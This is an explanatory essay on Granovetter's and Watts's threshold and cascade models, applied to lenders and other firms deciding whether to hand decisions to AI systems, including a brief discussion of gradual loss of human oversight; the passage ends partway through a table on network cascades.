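# Threshold models of cascades, from Granovetter to Watts, and the tipping of delegation to AI

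## Delegation as a decision that depends on what others do

A threshold model describes mathematically how a choice spreads through a group when each member waits until enough others have made it. Researchers have used such models for riots, bank runs, new technologies and changing social norms. Two versions became standard. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that whether a choice stalls or sweeps through a crowd depends on how willingness to join is distributed among its members. In 2002 Duncan Watts worked out when a single adopter can tip a large network in which each member watches only a few others. People and firms now deciding whether to hand a decision to an AI system may follow the same logic.

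### What counts as delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system make a class of decisions, or carry out a task, that a person used to handle. Advice alone does not count, however heavily people rely on it. For example, a lender whose loan officer reads each personal loan application and signs the approvals might buy an AI system that estimates how likely an applicant is to default. If the officer weighs the estimate against the file and then signs or refuses, the lender is using AI but has not delegated the decision. If the system approves the loan and the money goes out without anyone's signature, the lender has delegated it.

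The line between advice and delegation matters because permission to act changes the consequences of a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, lists among the changes the speed, scope and reversibility of consequences and the loss of the chance to review an action beforehand. A loan officer who distrusts a system's estimate can stop that loan, but a lender that has delegated approval may learn of the same error only when repayments fail, after the system has approved many similar loans.

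Some lending already works this way. More than 100 banks and credit unions use the AI models of Upstart, an online lending marketplace. Upstart reports that more than 90% of loans go through with no human intervention on its side, but this figure doesn't show what partner banks' staff still check.

Surveys mostly count use of AI, which is much more common than delegation. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from the same survey that only one in 50 uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, while 55% involved some automated decision-making. The first figure is a share of firms and the others are shares of uses, so they can't be subtracted, but a lender that saw only the 75% would have badly overestimated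 how much its rivals had delegated. Newer figures are higher and no easier to interpret. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 52% were adopting agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some autonomy. More than half of that 52% were still running pilots, in which a person may still give every approval.

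It is harder to say whether a lender has delegated when the loan officer still signs but has four hundred files a day and clicks "approve" on whatever the system proposes. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. This lender has kept formal authority but given away most of its real authority. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, go further and count as delegation any consequential decision in which a person adopts an AI system's recommendation with little checking or thought. Their definition covers this officer, but it makes delegation very hard to observe, and they concede that most existing studies measure intentions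 or self-reported use. A workable test is whether the officer has the time and information to refuse, and sometimes does. If not, the lender has delegated the decision.

### Why one lender watches another

Suppose the lender has nine rivals for the same borrowers. While all nine keep their loan officers, approving loans without an officer's signature saves some wages but adds a risk that no rival is taking. Once five rivals approve loans in minutes, a lender that takes three days loses applicants, and those it keeps may be the ones the fast lenders turned down. The disadvantage of keeping loan officers grows with each rival that switches. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure throughout the economy, with companies that insist on strict human oversight falling behind those willing to cede control, perhaps until they could no longer compete.

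A lender can also learn from its rivals. It cannot easily know in advance whether an AI system will approve too many bad loans, but it can watch what happens to the lenders that use one first. The effect is easier to measure with rooftop solar panels. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, a review of research on tipping points, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) cite Californian data in which one additional installation raised the probability of another by close to a percentage point. Lenders probably learn from each other more slowly, because their approval procedures, unlike solar panels, are not in plain view.

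Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, distinguish adoption based on learning from other kinds of copying. In learning-based adoption, which economists call an informational cascade, each newcomer assumes that its predecessors knew something and follows them despite its own doubts. A little public information can reverse the cascade. One lender's published losses might be enough, though the same news would have less effect on a lender that delegated because its customers were leaving.

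Whether a lender delegates also depends on what people consider acceptable. The first lender to approve loans without a human reader has to defend the practice alone, while later ones can point to others that already do it. It is also currently unsettled who answers for a bad decision. In the Cambridge survey, regulators most often placed primary responsibility on the financial institution (38% did), but only 18% of the firms agreed. A cautious lender therefore has good reason to wait for others to go first. Krueger and colleagues describe norms of this kind as self-reinforcing, since a behaviour becomes more socially rewarded as more people take it up.

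Lenders that delegate in the same year may simply have noticed the same cheaper, better model, without influencing one another. Granovetter discusses this problem using Max Weber's example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas when rain starts, each because of the rain. He argues that private reasons also help set a person's threshold. Someone in a suit that must not get wet will open an umbrella sooner than others, but may still look around first. Granovetter accepts that a threshold model has nothing to explain if nearly everyone would act, or refuse to act, whatever others did. Evidence about lenders is needed to tell whether they fall between these extremes.

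### Ten lenders

A lender's threshold is the share of relevant others that must have delegated before it does. Granovetter places it at the point where the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs, so it reflects the wage bill, the speed of rivals and the fear of a regulator together. A lender with a threshold of zero delegates whatever others do, while one with a threshold of 80% waits for most of the industry. The threshold distribution F(r) gives the share of the population whose threshold is r or lower.

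Harris and Topaz give an example with ten people that also works for ten lenders. Because the group is so small, it is simpler to state thresholds as numbers of lenders than as shares. The example compares two groups with the same average threshold, 4.5. In the first group, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The lender with a threshold of 0 delegates for reasons of its own, which is enough for the lender with a threshold of 1 to delegate. Two lenders have then delegated, which is enough for the lender with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have delegated. In the second group, five lenders have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9. The first five delegate at once, but the others never do, because they need to see nine lenders delegate and see only five.

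| Lenders that have delegated so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders whose threshold this meets, first group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Lenders whose threshold this meets, second group | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

An equilibrium is a level of adoption at which the number of lenders willing to delegate equals the number that already have, so no others want to join. In terms of shares, F(r) = r. The first group has one equilibrium, at ten. The second has two, at five and at ten, and adoption that starts from zero stops at five. If a regulator or a change of ownership forced four of the five cautious lenders to delegate, the last would follow. Every lender would then see nine others delegating, and none would want to go back.

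A seed is a person, firm or small group that adopts first for its own reasons, and a cascade is the chain of adoptions it sets off. The first group has a cascade, and its seed is the lender with threshold 0. Without that lender, the other nine would never replace their loan officers. The second group has five adoptions but no cascade, because each of the five would have delegated whatever the others did.

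### Schelling's neighbourhoods

Granovetter credits the idea of a behavioural threshold to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling asked how American neighbourhoods become almost entirely white or almost entirely black (an earlier version, *Models of Segregation*, was a 1969 RAND Corporation memorandum). He supposed that residents differ in the ratio of black to white neighbours they will accept. Each departure changes the ratio for those who remain, and may push the next least tolerant household past its limit. A neighbourhood can therefore have several stable states, and can shift from mixed to segregated even though many residents would have been content with the mixture.

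Schelling took the word "tipping" from Morton Grodzins, who in 1957 cited 20% black residents as a common estimate of the point at which white residents in some eastern cities began to leave. Schelling found no reason for tipping to begin at the typical resident's limit. The tipping point depends on the whole range of tolerances, just as the outcome for the ten lenders depends on more than their average threshold of 4.5.

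He also noticed that people may act on the numbers they expect. He discusses a neighbourhood of about 700 houses where the sale of a third house to a black family convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. Within about three years, more than half the houses had changed hands in this way. Similarly, a lender that expects its rivals to delegate next year may start now, and a simple count of adopters would then make its threshold look lower than it is.

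Schelling was not the first either. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces an early version to a 1954 article by Herbert Simon on voters who favour whichever candidate they expect to win. Schelling was mostly interested in showing that several equilibria could exist, and Granovetter added the question of which one a group reaches when it starts with nobody taking part.

### A change that nobody chose

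This bears on what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that happens in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. In their account, these institutions have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without human work and judgement. As AI replaces both, people lose influence, and the loss could become effectively irreversible. Each step may be reasonable for whoever takes it. A lender that delegates gets cheaper and faster approvals, but if all lenders delegate, the industry may be left with few people who can judge a loan. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions already named the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" as a risk.

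Threshold models offer one mechanism by which such steps could add up, and they explain how the total could come as a surprise. They do not show that the result would be bad. Granovetter stresses that a person's threshold does not indicate how much they like the equilibrium they end up in. He mentions interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to break the law but went along because they would have lost status by refusing in front of the others. Similarly, ten lenders could all delegate even though most would have preferred that none did, but one would have to ask them to find out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the larger thesis, objecting that accounts of this type assume uninterrupted technological progress.

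Financial regulators have raised a more modest version of the concern. In the FCA's *The Mills Review* (July 2026), Sheldon Mills argues that as AI moves "from recommending to acting", risk shifts from harm within a single firm towards harm to the whole system. He doubts that full autonomy would suit current British rules or public opinion.

### What the models simplify

Delegation comes in degrees, but Granovetter's model covers only yes-or-no choices. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) represents delegation as a weight α between 0 and 1, so that the firm's action is α times the AI system's recommendation plus (1 − α) times the recommendation of a method the firm has already validated. A weight makes sense for a quantity such as a credit limit, but approvals are harder to average, and a lender would more likely delegate small loans and keep large ones. A threshold model fits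 that lender well enough if we treat each class of loan as a separate choice with its own threshold.

The assumption that thresholds are fixed is a more serious problem. Granovetter's model needs them to stay fixed only until the group reaches an equilibrium, which is plausible for a riot that lasts an evening. But a lender may take a year to change how it approves loans, and the available AI models will have changed several times by then. Suppose the second group is stuck at five adopters, as before. If a better AI model lowers the cautious lenders' thresholds from 9 to 5, all five of them delegate at once, and someone who saw only the adoption count would see a long period without change and then a jump. A scandal could raise thresholds again, but in the simplest version of the threshold model, a lender that has delegated never stops.

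The last simplification is that everyone can see what everyone else has done, and Granovetter considers what happens when they cannot. If all members misjudge the numbers by the same amount, the mathematics is unchanged. If adopters hide their choice, many people's thresholds may have been met without their knowing it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called pluralistic ignorance. Lenders have reasons to hide that they delegate, and the unread signature can hide it unintentionally, because rivals see a lender that still appears to rely on its officers. In the first group of ten, if the lender at threshold 0 delegates and hides it, the lender at threshold 1 sees nobody delegating, and adoption stops at one lender.

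## 1978: how the spread of thresholds decides whether adoption stalls or sweeps

An outsider who learned that only one lender in ten had delegated its loan approvals would probably conclude that the other nine opposed the idea, even if they had held back only because the first lender had hidden its choice.

When Granovetter published his 1978 paper, sociologists mostly explained what groups did by the norms and values of their members. If most of a crowd joined a riot, they assumed that most had come to share a belief in favour of rioting, either beforehand or on the spot. Granovetter argued against this kind of inference. He accepted that norms and motives matter, but thought that knowing all of them would usually still not be enough to predict what the group would do, because the outcome also depends on how the members' preferences combine. His models take the preferences as given and work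 out what the group will do.

Granovetter applied the argument even to lynch mobs. On his account, each member arrives willing to join once enough others have, and the mob does not change that member's values or threshold. Only the number of others who have joined changes.

Game theory could already model choices that depend on other people's choices, but it handled large, varied groups badly. The psychologist Roger Brown had treated a stampede from a burning theatre as a game between two players, one person and everybody else, which works only if everybody has the same preferences. Granovetter instead gave each person a single number, the threshold, and modelled their decisions as a sequence.

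### A crowd of 100

Granovetter's main example is 100 people milling about in a square, with riot thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each. The thresholds follow the same pattern as in the first group of ten lenders, and the result is the same. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and eventually all 100 riot.

He then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The instigator breaks the window as before, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51.

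Granovetter suggests that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first square, and in the second that "a demented troublemaker broke a window while a group of solid citizens looked on." In both cases reporters would be inferring the character of the crowd from what it did, though the two crowds differ in only one member.

The size of the riot depends on where the gap falls. If the missing person had been the one with a threshold of 60 instead of 1, the riot would have stopped at 60 people. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a complete cascade, which is that at every level of participation L short of the whole group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. Participation stops at the first level where this fails. The paper adds the extreme case of a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1.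 Each member would join as soon as one other person did, but nobody starts.

The same could happen with delegation to AI. A survey might find that nearly every firm in an industry would hand over a class of decisions as soon as one competitor had done it, yet years might pass before any firm did. Granovetter thought his models were most useful in situations like this, where average preferences favour an action but nobody takes it.

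### From thresholds to an equilibrium

Going through a crowd person by person becomes tedious, so Granovetter derives a formula, which he credits to Christopher Winship. Let time run in rounds. In each round everyone looks at how many have joined so far and decides. Write r(t) for the share of the group that has joined by round t. The people taking part in the next round are exactly those whose thresholds are r(t) or lower, and F, the threshold distribution, gives their share. Therefore

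r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

If 60% of a crowd has joined after two rounds, participation in the third round is F(0.6), the share of people with thresholds of 60% or less. If nobody has joined at the start, the first round brings in the instigators, who make up a share F(0) of the crowd. F never falls as r rises, so participation can only grow or stay the same, and it must eventually settle at an equilibrium, where r(t+1) = r(t) and therefore F(r) = r.

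One can also find the equilibrium on a graph with r on the horizontal axis, F(r) on the vertical axis, and a 45-degree line where the two are equal. A vertical line from the current participation on the horizontal axis meets the curve at the height of next round's participation. A horizontal line from there to the 45-degree line turns that height into a new horizontal position, and the two steps repeat. The path climbs like a staircase as long as the curve lies above the 45-degree line, because more people are willing to take part than already do. It ends where the curve first crosses the line from above.

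The reaction slope decides whether an equilibrium survives a disturbance. Suppose an industry has settled at some level of delegation and a new owner orders one more firm to delegate. If the reaction slope is s, this firm brings in s others on average, those bring in s² more, and so on. When s is below 1, the additions shrink and the total comes to 1/(1 − s) firms, counting the one the owner forced. That is 1.25 firms at a slope of 0.2 and ten at 0.9. When s is above 1, the additions grow, and adoption keeps spreading until it reaches a flatter part of the curve. Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, state that an equilibrium is stable if the slope of F there is below 1, which on the graph means that the curve crosses the 45-degree line from above. Where the curve crosses it from below, the equilibrium is a tipping point, and a small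 change in participation in either direction leads to further change in the same direction.

The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is a borderline case. In a very large crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, the curve lies on the 45-degree line, so its slope is 1. Such a crowd has no tendency to return to any particular level of participation after a disturbance, which is why replacing one person in 100 could have such a large effect.

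### One hundred firms

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter repeated the exercise with a normal distribution, the bell curve, which he considered a natural guess where nothing in particular distorts people's preferences. He kept the group at 100 and the average threshold at 25, and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds scatter around the average. As the standard deviation increases from zero, the equilibrium number of rioters rises gradually to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. With still more scatter, it slowly declines towards 50, because people with very high thresholds become more common.

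Suppose the 100 people are firms deciding whether to delegate some class of decisions. The average firm waits until 25 have delegated. Thresholds below zero are treated as zero, so those firms delegate whatever the others do. Solving F(r) = r for four values of the standard deviation gives the following results.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Firms delegating when adoption settles | Reaction slope at that level | Tipping point beyond which the rest follow |
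|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 14.4 |
| 11 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 12.2 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.72 | 8.6 |
| 12.3 | nearly all 100 | close to 0 | none |

The firm counts include fractions because the formula treats the industry as a smooth curve, so 0.8 firms means 0.8% of a very large industry. The average threshold is the same in every row.

A wider spread of thresholds produces more firms that will hardly ever delegate and more that need little encouragement. Adoption starts with the willing firms, so they decide whether it gets going, and the reluctant firms matter only at the end. About 0.6% of firms would delegate unprompted at a standard deviation of 10, compared with about 2.1% at 12.3.

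The last column shows why the jump happens. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, the curve meets the 45-degree line at a low stable level, at a tipping point above it, and again near 100. As the spread of thresholds grows, the low level rises and the tipping point falls until they meet at about six firms, where the curve just touches the line. Beyond that spread, neither exists. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) identifies this as a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and vanish. The reaction slope climbs towards 1 as the two levels approach each other, and later research on warning signs before a cascade drew on this.

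Granovetter could explain mathematically why a slight change in the spread of preferences has so large an effect, but he admitted that he saw no obvious sociological reason for it. He expected that nobody would think to look for the cause in the spread. Someone comparing two industries whose thresholds have standard deviations of 12 and 12.3 would more likely credit a bold regulator or a charismatic chief executive for the difference in adoption.

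Just past the critical spread, adoption starts slowly and then speeds up sharply. At a standard deviation of 12.3, it takes about 30 rounds to reach ten firms, and the other 90 follow in about six more. Adoption is slowest near the sixth firm, where the curve is only about an eighth of a firm above the 45-degree line and each round adds almost nothing. After 20 rounds, about seven firms would have delegated, and the industry would look much like one that had permanently settled at four. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts. If firms reconsidered once a quarter, 30 rounds would take seven and a half years, and the assumption that thresholds stay fixed would fail long before then.

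### Cheaper products and temporary pushes

Even a small fall in the average threshold can make adoption jump, without any increase in the spread. In the industry with a standard deviation of 12, lowering the average from 25 to 24.6 removes the low equilibrium, and all the firms delegate.

Granovetter and Soong assume that a price cut lowers everyone's threshold, which lifts the whole curve. As the price falls, sales at first rise gradually. Once the curve touches the 45-degree line, the next small price cut makes sales jump to the entire population. No price produces the sales volumes in between. A company that had seen only the gradual rise would have no reason to expect the jump.

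They also point out that a temporary price cut can raise sales permanently. Where sales have a low stable level and a tipping point above it, a seller could cut the price until sales pass the tipping point, then restore the old price without losing the new customers. Something similar could work for a company selling AI systems. In the industry where delegation had settled at four firms, the company would need to get five more to delegate, perhaps by selling at a loss for a while. Thresholds could then return to their old levels, and the other 91 firms would still follow.

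Ishikawa and Fontanari calculate what share of a population must adopt regardless of what others do for everyone else to follow. In one example, thresholds cluster symmetrically around one half, with few very low or very high ones, so that F(r) = 3r² − 2r³. If a share s of the population adopts unconditionally, the equilibrium condition becomes r = s + (1 − s)F(r). Adoption settles a little below a quarter of the population if s is just under one ninth, but everyone adopts if s is just over one ninth. If firms in an industry had these thresholds, a government requirement that 10% of them delegate would lead to modest further adoption, while a 12% requirement would eventually lead all of them to delegate.

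These calculations assume that more adopters always make adoption more attractive. Granovetter noticed that restaurants are an exception, because diners avoid both empty ones and ones so crowded that the wait is unbearable. Granovetter and Soong therefore give each person a second, higher threshold at which they stop. In their example, 45% of men buy narrow ties this season. If 60% of men have a lower threshold of 45% or less, and 25% have already reached their upper threshold, then the difference, 35%, will buy them next season. Participation can now go down as well as up, and if the curve is steep enough, it never settles. As the curve gets steeper, participation swings between two levels, then four, then eight, and finally moves in a way that looks random although no chance is involved.

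Some lenders may have upper thresholds, levels of adoption above which they would rather use human loan officers. If 90% of the market approved loans without an officer, a lender that advertised human review might win the customers who dislike the change. If enough lenders did this, delegation would level off or swing back and forth, which a model with a single threshold per firm would not capture.

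### Luck in who turns up

Granovetter chose the thresholds of his 100 people in the square, but he also asked what happens when a crowd forms by chance. In his example, 1% of a city's people have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%, and each crowd is a random sample of 100 of them. If a crowd matched the city exactly, everyone in it would riot. But the chance that a random crowd contains no instigator, meaning someone with a threshold of 0%, is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 0.37, and in that case nobody riots. The chance that it contains exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1% is 0.14, and in that case one person riots. Granovetter adds these to get 0.51 (without rounding, the sum is 0.501). About half of all crowds drawn from this city would therefore produce one rioter or none.

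A complete riot is much rarer. Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, notes that the step-by-step condition for a full cascade also appears in an old counting problem about parking. Drivers enter a one-way street in turn, and each takes the first free space at or after their favourite. The problem is to count the lists of favourites that leave every driver parked. The solution gives a probability of (n+1)^(n−1)/n^n that everyone in a crowd of n riots, which is about 2.7% for 100 people.

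Two cities with identical populations could thus have very different riot histories, and comparing the cities would not reveal why. Granovetter used this idea to reinterpret a finding by the sociologist Seymour Spilerman, who had studied the racial disorders that occurred in American cities between 1961 and 1968. Spilerman found that, apart from region, the only city characteristic with an important effect on the number and severity of disorders was the absolute size of the black population. He explained this by personal attributes, since a larger population contains more individuals disposed to take part. Granovetter suggested instead that larger cities had more occasions for a riot. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten gatherings has only a 35% chance, although thresholds are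 the same in both.

Luck matters in the bell-curve case too. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 random crowds of 100 people at Granovetter's critical values, an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Nearly everybody joined in a quarter of the crowds, and the cascade failed in the rest. Crowds of 1,000 at the same values were about as unpredictable.

This weakens the table of 100 firms. At a standard deviation of 12, the curve dips below the 45-degree line by at most a third of a firm, near the sixth firm. In a real industry of 100 firms drawn at random from such a population, the number with thresholds of six or less would typically differ from its expected value by two or three. So an industry at 12 might well tip, and one at 12.3 might stall. The boundary is sharp only in very large populations. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that the range of conditions in which chance decides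 the outcome shrinks with the square root of population size, so it is ten times narrower for 10,000 firms than for 100. For an industry with a few dozen large firms, the range would be wide, and a forecast could give only the odds of each outcome.

### Friends in the crowd

So far everyone has given everyone else equal weight, but Granovetter also let friends count for more than strangers. If everyone counts equally, a person with a threshold of 50% stays out when 48 of 100 people in the crowd are rioting. But if he knows 20 of them, 15 of whom are rioting, and each friend counts double, he in effect sees 63 rioters among 120 people, or 52.5%, and joins.

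Granovetter's team ran computer simulations that scattered friendships at random through both of his crowds of 100. In the crowd with no threshold of 1, the riot of one person rarely grew beyond five or ten, whatever the pattern of ties. In the crowd with the full set of thresholds, almost any pattern of friendship upset the equilibrium of 100, and for most combinations of settings the most common result was a single rioter. The chain stays unbroken only if each person reacts to the exact total, and friendship distorts the total each one perceives. Granovetter thought social ties may make very little difference where an equilibrium is very stable, but may overwhelm individual preferences where it is unstable.

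In the crowd with the gap, friendships disturbed the outcome most when people knew about a quarter of the others, and less when they knew fewer or more. Granovetter couldn't explain this pattern. Everyone in these simulations saw the whole crowd; Watts later studied networks in which each member sees only a few others.

Granovetter made less progress on crowds that are spread out. Researchers had counted more than 1,850 incidents over five days in the 1965 riot in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, and no participant could have reacted to all of them. He pictured such a riot as many small crowds with some movement between them. A rioter who leaves one crowd for another may set off the second, but may also shrink the first below someone's threshold, so that people there drop out one after another. Moderate movement might therefore spread a riot further than heavy movement. The closest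 parallel for delegation is probably an international bank that gets used to automatic approvals in one country and introduces them in another, where none of its competitors has yet delegated.

### Measuring thresholds

Applying the model requires a threshold distribution, and thresholds are hard to observe. Granovetter compared them to demand curves, which describe what a buyer would do at prices that mostly never occur. He proposed inferring thresholds after the fact, so that a household that adopted an innovation after seven others in its village would be assigned a threshold of seven. He conceded that this explains nothing by itself, since the thresholds only restate the order of events. But one could then relate them to education, age or social position, and use that relation to predict thresholds, and therefore outcomes, in villages the innovation had not yet reached.

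David Dozier tried this in a 1977 dissertation, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He estimated the relation between women's characteristics and their thresholds in 18 villages, then used it to predict adoption in the other five. Where the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than ordinary statistical methods. Where they explained more than half, it predicted far better, and many of its predictions were nearly exact. Granovetter cautioned against giving this result too much weight, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period began and were closely tied to adoption itself.

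More seriously, the recording rule overstates thresholds, as Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017) show in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*. Suppose three people all know one another, and one has a threshold of 0 while the other two have a threshold of 1. The first adopts, and then the others do, one after the other. The rule records a threshold of 2 for the last person, who had seen two adopters by then but needed only one. In one simulated network, everybody had a threshold of 20% of their contacts, yet the rule produced thresholds spread almost evenly from low to high, and about a tenth of the members appeared to have waited for all their contacts. Among 3.2 million Twitter users, they found that about 20% of first uses of a hashtag left the user's threshold uncertain.

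This error is especially likely with firms, because they seldom reconsider their procedures. A lender that reviews its loan approvals once a year may find that four rivals have delegated since the last review, and delegate too, though one rival might have been enough. An analyst who recorded its threshold as four, and made the same mistake with other lenders, would judge the industry harder to tip than it is.

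Researchers can instead ask people in advance what they would do at each level of adoption. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, did this with 399 participants and real payments. Each "product" was an urn of 40 balls. Participants who adopted it drew one ball, worth 300 points if blue and nothing if orange, while those who declined got a guaranteed 100 points. Participants said whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had. The researchers varied the share of blue balls and hid the colours of some.

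About 93% of the responses fitted a single threshold, which gives some support to Granovetter's basic assumption. The distribution of thresholds varied greatly with the product. For an attractive urn with every ball visible, the average threshold among adopters was 0.30 peers out of four, and only 14% of participants made their choice depend on others. When half the balls were hidden, the average rose to 1.59 and the share who depended on others rose to 58%. Thresholds were lower for attractive urns than for unattractive ones.

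This suggests that firms deciding whether to delegate to AI will watch each other most closely while nobody knows how well a system performs, and that published results could shift a whole industry's thresholds at once. But the experiment captures only part of a firm's situation. Participants cared about their peers' choices because those choices carried information about the urn, whereas a lender also loses customers to faster rivals and worries about its regulator.

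Five possible levels of peer adoption are also far too coarse to distinguish a standard deviation of 12 from one of 12.3, and a survey of firms is unlikely to do much better. Granovetter thought that exact thresholds mattered less than the range of conditions over which an equilibrium would hold. A rough measurement could place an industry at a standard deviation of about 5, where the low equilibrium is secure, or about 20, where it doesn't exist. Near 12, it could show only that a small change might have a very large effect.

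## 2002: when one adopter can tip a network

Suppose 10,000 lenders all have a threshold of 18%. If each of them watches the whole industry, as in Granovetter's crowd, delegation spreads only once 1,800 lenders have delegated for reasons of their own. But if each lender watches just five others, the first to delegate is 20% of the lenders that each of its contacts watches, so all of them follow. Dodds (2017), in *A simple person's approach to understanding the contagion condition*, attributes the difference to ignorance. People who see only a few others know less about the whole population, so one adopter can be enough to move them.

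Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out when adoption can spread from one adopter through an entire network. He wanted to explain why a system can withstand many small shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different. His examples include obscure books that became hits on small marketing budgets and the power failure that spread across the western United States on 10 August 1996.

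### Who watches whom

Each member of the network can see the choices of some others, its contacts. It adopts once the share of its contacts that have adopted reaches its threshold, φ. At the start only the seed has adopted. The others then take turns checking their contacts, in random order, until nobody else wants to adopt. Because adoption is permanent, the order affects how fast a cascade runs but not who ends up adopting, as Porter and Gleeson explain in *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014).

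Watts used the share of contacts who had adopted, rather than their number, because any one signal matters less to someone who receives many. A share threshold suits a lender that worries about losing applicants, since its losses grow with the share of its rivals that are faster. It is less suited to a lender waiting for proof that the regulator will tolerate automatic approvals, because one example is enough however many rivals the lender watches. Porter and Gleeson describe a related model in which members count adopters instead, which makes it easier for well-connected members to adopt.

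In the simplest version of the network, every pair of members has the same small probability of being contacts. The number of contacts per member then follows a Poisson distribution with mean z. If z is eight, about 14% of members have exactly eight contacts and 10% have four or fewer.

Watts admitted that real networks look different and chose random ones because they are easier to analyse. In a large, sparse random network, short loops are so uncommon that a seed's contacts almost never know one another, so early in a cascade no member sees more than one adopter. This poorly describes lenders in the same city, who probably all watch each other. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) reviews later extensions of the analysis to several more realistic kinds of network, including ones whose links change over time.

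### Vulnerable members

A member is vulnerable if one adopting contact is enough to tip it. For a member with k contacts, one adopter is a share of 1/k, so the member is vulnerable if 1/k is at least its threshold φ. This means it can have at most K* contacts, where K* is 1/φ rounded down. At a threshold of 18%, 1/φ is about 5.6, so K* is 5. A lender with five contacts delegates when one of them does, because that one is 20% of its contacts. For a lender with six contacts, one is only 17%, so it keeps its loan officers.

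Watts calls the remaining members stable. They need at least two adopting contacts, and early in a cascade nobody has two, so adoption can only pass from one vulnerable member to the next. If all the seed's contacts are stable, nobody else adopts. Otherwise, adoption spreads through the cluster of vulnerable members connected to the seed and usually stops there.

Watts conjectured that a global cascade is possible only if vulnerable members form a connected cluster that takes up a fixed share of the network, however large the network is. Researchers can look for such a cluster before anyone has adopted, so they don't need to follow every possible cascade step by step. The conjecture also led him to suggest that an innovation's success may depend less on the innovators than on whether the people most ready to copy them are connected to one another.

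### The cascade condition

Watts derived the condition for such a cluster with generating functions, which represent a whole probability distribution as a single function. Dodds, Harris and Payne (2011) reach the same result in *Direct, physically-motivated derivation of the contagion condition for spreading processes* by following adoption along a single link.

When a lender delegates, the lenders that watch it tend to have more contacts than lenders picked at random, because a lender with ten contacts is at the end of ten links and one with two contacts is at the end of only two. If p_k is the share of all lenders with k contacts, the probability that a link leads to a lender with k contacts is k·p_k/z.

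This lender delegates if it is vulnerable. The probability of that is F(1/k), the share of lenders with thresholds of 1/k or lower. If it does delegate, it exposes its other k − 1 contacts, leaving out the one that tipped it. Multiplying the three factors and adding up over all values of k gives the average number of new links that one link brings into play:

R = Σ (k·p_k/z) · F(1/k) · (k − 1).

Dodds calls R the gain ratio. In a sparse network, a cascade dies out if R is below 1 and can keep growing if R is above 1. The reaction slope plays the same role in Granovetter's crowd, but R counts only members whom one contact can tip.

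Watts obtained the same condition from the average size of a vulnerable cluster. Let P_v be the share of members that are vulnerable, and let z_v be the sum of k·F(1/k)·p_k, which is the average number of contacts when every stable member counts as having none. If one picks a member at random and counts zero whenever it is stable, the average size of the cluster it belongs to is

⟨n⟩ = P_v + z_v² / (z − Σ k(k − 1)·F(1/k)·p_k).

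The sum in the denominator equals z times R. As R approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so the average cluster size grows without limit. Once R exceeds 1, one cluster spans the network.

In a random network where everyone has the same threshold, the condition becomes much simpler. F(1/k) is 1 for members with up to K* contacts and 0 for the rest. The Poisson formula is p_k = e^(−z)·z^k/k!, and multiplying it by k(k − 1) cancels the two largest factors of k!, leaving z² times p_(k−2). Summing from k = 2 to K* and dividing by z gives

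R = z · P(N ≤ K* − 2),

where N is a Poisson variable with mean z. The cascade window is the range of z and φ for which this is greater than 1, and its edges are where it equals 1.

### Eight contacts on average

Suppose lenders watch eight others on average and all have the same threshold. The formulas give the following results for three thresholds.

| Threshold φ | Most contacts a vulnerable lender can have | Share of lenders that are vulnerable | Gain ratio R | Average cluster around a vulnerable lender |
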